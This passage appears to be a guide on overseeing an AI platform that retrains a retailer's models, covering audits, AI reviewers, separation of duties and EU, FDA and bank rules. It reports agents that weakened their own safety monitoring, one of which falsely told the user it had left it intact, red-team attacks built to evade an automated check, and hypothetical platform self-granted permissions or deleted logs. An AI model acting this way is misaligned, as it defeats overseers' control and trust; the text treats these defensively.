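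When people review only the cases that software flags, nobody looks at the ones it misses. An alert can also come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier actions.

A random audit can estimate how much the other methods miss. An auditor draws decisions at random, whether or not anything flagged them, and examines each one thoroughly. This requires a complete log, and only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. If a share p of decisions is faulty and the auditor checks n of them, then

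chance of finding at least one faulty decision = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the platform's decisions are faulty, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At ten checks a week, the review takes 30 weeks.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
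| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognises only a share d of them, p becomes p × d. Participants in the emissions experiment recognised 31% of rule-based errors. At that rate, 300 checks would have only a 61% chance of finding a fault, and a 95% chance would take about 965 checks. The retailer would therefore gain from shallower checks at this recognition rate only if each took less than about nine minutes.

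Random audits offer little protection against rare, severe faults. Suppose 1% of decisions contain a fault that costs $1,000, and 0.01% contain one that costs $2 million. Averaged over all decisions, the common fault costs $10 per decision and the rare one $200. But an audit of 300 random decisions has a 95% chance of finding the common fault and only a 3% chance of finding the rare one. Raising the chance of finding the rare fault to 95% would take 30,000 checks, and a platform that makes 100 decisions a week would need almost six years to make that many decisions. Even if an audit finds the rare fault, the business has probably already lost the money.

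The retailer should therefore choose some of the changes it reviews by how much harm they could do. If five of the week's 100 changes could delete data or alter payments, people should review all five before they take effect. Ten of the remaining reviews can go to a random sample and five to changes the software has flagged. A program outside the platform should draw the random sample only after the platform has made its decisions, so that the platform can't handle the audited decisions differently.

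### AI that reviews AI

An AI reviewer can check all 100 changes for much less money than human reviewers would cost. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes having one advanced AI agent monitor another as typical. When Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers had seen, the check blocked 937 of them (89%). Its performance did not fall as sessions got longer.

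Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work. Still, the controlled experiment leaves little doubt that software is better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command.

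A further AI reviewer may add much less, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faulty changes. If their errors are independent, two reviewers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But suppose there are some faults that no model recognises, perhaps because all the models learned from similar text. If these make up a share s of all faults, and each reviewer independently misses a share m of the rest, then k reviewers together miss

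s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

With s = 4% and m = 6.25%, a single reviewer still misses 10% of all faults.

| Number of AI reviewers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% |

The second reviewer helps in both cases, but the third adds almost nothing when the reviewers share a blind spot. With the correlations researchers have measured between models from the same family, two such reviewers would be at about 4.2%, close to the right-hand column. More reviewers also cause more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, three together flag about 14%, and checking those would take people seven of their ten hours.

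A hurried person tends to miss the same things as an automated check, so the two checks are not independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 commands. People caught six of these, but would have caught about 17 if they had noticed them as often as the others. Together, the person and the software would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. People add more when they do something the software hasn't done, such as asking the new chat assistant for a refund.

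AI reviewers may also defer to the tools they use. *Trusting the Tool* tests this with language models that look for security flaws in code and receive the results of a scanning program. The retailer can reduce this risk by withholding the platform's verdict from the AI reviewer, as it hides the consequences of a low score from an evaluator. It should also make one reviewer responsible for each change, because agents in a team tend to leave problems to one another.

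The AI reviewer also has to be checked, and the retailer needs evidence for this that doesn't come from a model's judgement, because any model that checked the reviewer would itself need checking. The retailer's bank statement shows how much it has paid in refunds, card networks report disputed charges, and parcel carriers record when goods arrive. The platform cannot change any of these records. If the AI reviewer has approved every change to the chat assistant but refunds have doubled, a person must find out why.

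Outside measurements are often slow, and they cover only some kinds of harm. The retailer can supplement them with a hidden test. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that built attacks to get past the automated check. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The retailer's auditors could keep a similar set of faulty changes and run them through the AI reviewer every month. If the platform gained access to the set, the auditors would have to replace it.

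### Separation of duties

In accounting, separation of duties means that the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. For a managing platform, it means the platform does not write its own release gates, grant its own permissions, edit its own logs or control its own stop switch.

| Control | What could happen if the platform held it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Release gates | It lowers a threshold to let a failing version through | People write the tests, and the platform can only run them |
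| Permissions | It gives itself the right to issue refunds so that it can finish a test | An administrator grants access in a separate system |
| Logs | It deletes the record of a bad release while freeing disk space | The systems it calls write their own records to storage it can't alter |
| Stop switch | It has to stop itself while it is malfunctioning | A person cancels its credentials from another system |

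A platform can fail in these ways without trying to escape control. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitoring in place. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank them among its most severe. OpenAI suggested that they might be a case of "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

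The retailer can protect itself without knowing the explanation. It can deny agents write access to the monitoring so that they can't change it, rather than rely on an instruction that they could misread. To catch an alarm that has gone silent, a separate program can check for a signal from every monitor each minute and alert the engineer on call if one is missing. The alerts should go to a system that the platform doesn't run. OpenAI's developer service, for example, can send its safety alerts to a system that the customer's team operates.

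*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes software that keeps its records out of the agent's reach. The software logs the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them, and tracks which data went into each file. It also ties each approval to the exact action the person saw, so an agent can't get approval for one file and then send another. If the record is incomplete, the software returns "unknown" and blocks the action. In a test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

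Separating duties can delay a release, for example by a day if an administrator needs that long to grant access to a data table the release depends on. A small retailer may also have too few engineers to divide the work, in which case it could give some of the controls to another department. The finance team, for example, could hold the key to the log storage and approve changes to refund limits.

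The retailer also has to decide how far to trust the platform's explanations of its own decisions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected. A company should therefore verify a platform's stated reasons. For example, if the platform writes that it rolled back the fraud model because errors were rising, the reviewer should be able to see the rise in the checkout's own error log.

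The explanation is still useful because it gives the reviewer a starting point. But an approval request that contains only the platform's summary lets the platform determine what the reviewer sees, so the request should also include figures that separate software has taken from the original records. The retailer should also retest its oversight whenever the platform moves to a new language model, since checks that caught the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

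### The people it takes

Every managed model needs a named owner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that naming a manager who doesn't understand the system and can't change it does not make anyone truly responsible. The fraud model's owner should know which kinds of customer it tends to block by mistake, and must have the power to refuse a release. An owner who spends an hour a week on each model might manage four alongside other work, so the retailer needs about ten owners for its 40 models. Owners should come from the departments that use the models, since a warehouse manager will notice a strange forecast sooner than an engineer.

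UK financial firms have another reason to name the people responsible. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has reminded firms that use AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Someone on duty must also have the authority to halt the whole platform at any hour without asking a manager. A halt usually costs little because it freezes changes while the current models keep serving customers. Suppose an overnight halt delays 14 changes at a cost of $50 each, or $700 in total. If a platform malfunction has caused the chat assistant to approve false refunds worth $6,000 an hour, eight hours of it would cost $48,000. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of a malfunction exceeds 700/48,000, or about 1.5%. At that threshold, nearly all halts could be unnecessary, so the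 company must not blame the person who orders one.

Stopping the platform doesn't stop the chat assistant from approving refunds, and someone then has to roll the assistant back by hand because the platform can't. People lose this skill if they never use it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists a long line of research, beginning with the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, on how automation erodes people's ability to catch what machines miss. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly argues that hospitals have to maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI handles more of the samples, because nobody can oversee the work without it.

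Leaving a few routine decisions to staff keeps their judgement in practice, but it doesn't prepare them for a night when the platform is down. To prepare them, the retailer can halt the platform for one working day each quarter and have staff roll back a model, release a new version and retrain the delivery-date model, using only written instructions and their own credentials. Somebody should time each task. If a manual rollback takes three hours instead of the platform's half hour, a faulty version that does $1,000 of harm an hour will cost an extra $2,500 when the platform is unavailable.

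The first drill will probably reveal an expired password or instructions for a system that the retailer replaced last year. It may also show that only one engineer knows how to restore the fraud model. If so, the retailer has to train a second engineer before the first next goes on holiday.

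## Legal rules on automated changes and accountability

When the platform retrains a model overnight, the version in use the next morning is not the one the company tested and approved. For most of the retailer's 40 models this raises no legal question, because no law required approval. But some models need an authorisation or a formal assessment before anyone may use them, and the company has to know whether the authorisation or assessment still covers the retrained version.

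### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs is high-risk, but the retailer's fraud model is not, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud.

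The EU postponed these rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. An agent that redesigns an old model could therefore bring it under the Act.

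Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses the system in its work. A retailer that builds and uses its own hiring tool is both provider and deployer.

Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, for example on data, accuracy and human oversight. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sets out when a later change undoes that assessment. A change is a substantial modification if

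1. the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
2. it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The law then treats the system as new, and the provider must assess it again. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

The rules also exempt some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, these changes are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if it stays frozen between monthly retrainings, but the provider can probably get the same result under the first condition above by planning the retraining in the assessment.

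For the hiring tool, such a plan might allow monthly retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, with the same inputs and objective. It might also require the share of each age group that the tool shortlists to stay within three percentage points of the assessed version's share. If retraining cuts the share for applicants over 50 from 30% to 24%, the new version is outside the plan. The change probably also affects compliance, because the Act requires providers to look for and correct bias. The platform should block the new version until the provider has assessed it.

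For hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment without an outside body. In effect it approves its own plan, although the authorities can check it later.

Schnurr works through several changes to a hiring tool that a retailer has bought from a vendor:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this |
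| The retailer uses it for every advertised job, not only entry-level ones | Unclear, because the purpose grows but stays within hiring |
| The retailer retrains it on recent applications of the same kind | Unclear, because results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code and training data do not |
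| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

Three of the five are unclear, including the retraining that a managing platform would do most often. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this. Schnurr wants the guidelines to exclude routine updates from the regime, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exclusion.

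Judging each system separately also misses some risks. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and two other systems use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor recalibrates the first system, under a plan it declared in advance, to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably lawful without a new assessment. But the scores sent to the other two systems now have a different meaning, and the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The Act does not make clear who would have to reassess what.

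### Human oversight, logs and the deployer's duties

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

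These rules do not require a person to approve each retraining. If the plan covers a new version of the hiring tool, the platform may release it without that approval, as long as recruiters can still override its rankings.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly so that people can identify substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. The July amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the articles on oversight, logs and deployers.

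A six-month retention period is too short for many disputes. If an applicant complains after eight months, the retailer needs to know which version of the system ranked them, when that version was deployed and what data it was trained on. The retailer should keep at least the version history for longer, within the limits of data-protection law.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

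A managing platform could do the second or third without anyone intending it. For example, it might retrain a vendor's hiring tool on the retailer's performance reviews, which the first assessment did not consider. If that is a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider and must carry out the new assessment. The vendor is no longer the provider of that version, but it must cooperate. Since July, the law has specified that this includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests.

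The third way needs no technical change. If the platform picks the chat assistant's general-purpose language model to rank CVs, the retailer has turned it into a high-risk system. In this case, the original provider can refuse to cooperate if it clearly prohibited that use. The platform should therefore check the legal category of a job before it compares models on price and accuracy, and send any high-risk job to a person.

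Agents make the boundary harder to draw. Schnurr points out that the rule assumes somebody decides to change a system's purpose, but an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as one step in a larger task. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to connected systems and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. On that reading, a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among several models that each look harmless.

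### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before sale, and a significant change to authorised software normally needs a new application. If the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan as part of the first application, the manufacturer can make the changes in that plan without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

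An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take usable ultrasound images of the heart. In February 2020, the FDA authorised it together with a plan for future modifications, so the manufacturer could make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

A plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The table shows what a manufacturer might write to get retraining approved for software that detects eye disease in retinal scans.

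| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the same network up to four times a year on scans from more hospitals, with no new diseases or patient groups |
| Method | How the company collects the scans, how specialists label them, which separate scans it uses for testing, what score a version needs and how the company releases it |
| Impact assessment | The expected benefit (fewer missed cases), the main risk (worse results for groups with few scans) and the tests that control that risk |

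The method has to be precise enough that a program could apply it. Suppose a new version must find at least 90% of diseased eyes, with 95% confidence, in a test on 400 diseased eyes. A version that finds 372 scores 93%, with a confidence interval from about 90.5% to 95.5%, so it passes. One that finds 368 scores 92%, but its interval starts at 89.3%, so the manufacturer may not release it. If the plan provides for automatic changes, the platform can retrain, test and release versions by itself, but it can't choose an easier test.

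According to a summary on Mondaq, a change outside the plan may still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when it does. For example, a plan for retraining software on diabetic eye disease wouldn't cover adding glaucoma detection. The FDA's plans resemble the EU's exemption for changes determined in advance, but the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan before anyone relies on it, whereas under the EU rules the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own.

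### Model-risk guidance for banks

US bank supervisors take a different approach to a lender's credit models. They don't generally approve each one, but look at how the bank controls its models. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, relied on three practices:

- In validation, the bank checks a model's design, monitors it in use and compares its outputs with what actually happened. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year.
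- In effective challenge, experts who are independent of the model's developers criticise it, and have enough standing to get it changed.
- In the inventory, the bank records all its models, much as the model register does.

Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all three practices but gives banks much more discretion. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

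The new text has no test for when a recalibrated model becomes a new one. When and how thoroughly a model is validated depends partly on its purpose and on how often and how much it changes. A bank can therefore decide in its own policy that a monthly retraining needs only an automated check, while a new input or objective needs a full validation.

The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call new and rapidly evolving. If an agent retrains a bank's credit model, or a fixed rule starts the retraining every Monday, the guidance covers the credit model but not the agent or the rule. The bank's general risk management still has to cover the agent and the rule, but the agencies gave no details on how.

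The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of such AI. By June, examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. It mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

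Under the OCC's framework, controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says that a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a platform that can replace a credit model deserves strict controls even if it runs on a fixed schedule. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use after a material change and adapt its testing to models that a supplier updates continuously. But the framework guides examiners and creates no new requirements for banks.

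In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles include a model inventory, classification by risk, independent validation and monitoring. They also apply to models that recalibrate themselves. In practice, the bank has to limit how much recalibration may change such a model and decide when many small recalibrations add up to a change that needs validation.

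### One retraining under three regimes

Suppose a platform retrains three models on the same night, using newer data of the same kind and without changing their objectives. The table shows whether the earlier approval still holds for each model.

| Model | EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | FDA | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | Yes, if the first assessment planned for the retraining and the new version stays within its limits | Does not apply | No formal approval to lose; the bank's own policy decides how much validation the new version needs |
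| Diagnostic model | The same test, alongside the EU's rules on medical devices | Yes, if an authorised plan covers the retraining and the new version passes its tests | Does not apply |
| Product recommender | Not normally high-risk, so there is no assessment to repeat | Does not apply | Does not apply to a shop |

The recommender is the easiest case, which helps explain why companies such as YouTube can give agents so much freedom with ranking models. The credit model is the hardest. Suppose the retailer offers payment by instalments and the platform retrains the credit model. The new version predicts defaults slightly better but approves 52% of applicants under 25, down from 60%. Under the EU rules, how this change is treated depends on whether the provider's plan set a limit for age groups. A US bank would have to find the drop in approvals through its own validation. US credit law also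 requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, so the platform has to update the program that produces those reasons whenever it updates the model.

### Who answers for a harmful change

The customer's claim is usually against the business that made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The retailer would be in a similar position if its assistant promised refunds, whether an employee or a platform had released that version. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but few would accept the airline's argument.

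A new EU directive on product liability covers products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, even without fault, for defects that injure someone or damage private property, including defects from updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, so a hospital that retrained a diagnostic model on its own could take on that liability. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrongly refused loan.

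Whether the business can recover its money depends on its contracts and on what it can prove. Suppose the retailer's assistant approves false refunds overnight:

| Cause | Who probably bears the loss | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer set the release gate too loosely | The retailer | The gate's settings, with the date and the person who approved them |
| The platform released a version that had failed its gate | The retailer at first, then the platform's vendor if the contract allows a claim | The test result and the release command, both with the exact version number |
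| The supplier changed the language model without notice | The retailer at first, then the supplier if it had promised a fixed version or a warning | The model identifier for each answer, and the results of the same test questions before and after the change |

Without these records, an outsider cannot tell the three causes apart. The records should be stored where neither the platform nor its vendor can alter them, because the vendor has an interest in the outcome.

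The retailer's contract with the platform's vendor should state which changes the platform may make alone and who pays if it exceeds those limits. The contract with the model's supplier should cover notice of changes, access to logs, help with investigations, and sudden withdrawal of the model, like the one the US government ordered in June 2026. Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. The provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not.

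When a company modifies a system, the Act seems to impose no direct duty on it to tell the original provider, so contracts fill that gap. A supplier with thousands of customers also can't easily see what each has done with its model. Schnurr argues that clearer rules should place responsibility on whoever can best manage the risk. That is the retailer for a release gate and the supplier for an unannounced change to a language model.

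Even a valid claim may recover little, because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year and a bad release costs it $400,000, it bears $340,000 of the loss even though the vendor was at fault. Insurance may not cover the rest. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth started from a low base, but the retailer still has reason to ask its insurer whether the policy covers changes that software makes by itself.

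### Approval in advance or approval of each change

When every change needs approval, the reviewer can examine the actual new version and its test results. This is an advantage over a plan, whose writers have to guess what might go wrong. A reviewer could notice that the retrained credit model turns away young applicants even if nobody had thought to set a limit for them.

The main drawback is delay. The FDA aims to decide on its most common type of device application within 90 days of its own review time. If a manufacturer retrained its model every month and applied each time, about three newer versions would be waiting when the first decision arrived. Meanwhile, patients would get the old version, which may be getting worse. The manufacturer might also combine its changes into one large update, which is harder to test and to roll back. Frequent approvals also tire reviewers, as the experiments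 on human oversight showed.

Approval in advance avoids the delay and forces the company to choose its tests before it knows the results. A team that has already built a new version is tempted to find a reason why a failed test doesn't matter.

A company can write its plan for automated changes so broadly that it permits almost anything. Schnurr observes that providers in the EU can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment. Overly broad plans are a bigger danger where providers assess their own than where the FDA reviews them. Plans also go out of date. For example, tests that suited last year's applicants may not cover a group that has only just started to apply.

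Small changes can also add up, as they did in the simulated updates to diagnostic software, so a plan should compare each new version with all the approved versions, not just the latest. For effects that the plan doesn't measure, Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though this would add to the cost of compliance.

Approval in advance is the better rule when someone can already write down the test that a future version must pass. This is usually possible for retraining that keeps the same inputs, objective and users. The approved plan should set limits for each affected group and have an expiry date. A new purpose, objective or group of patients needs its own approval because the old tests were not written for it. Any change to the plan also needs its own approval.
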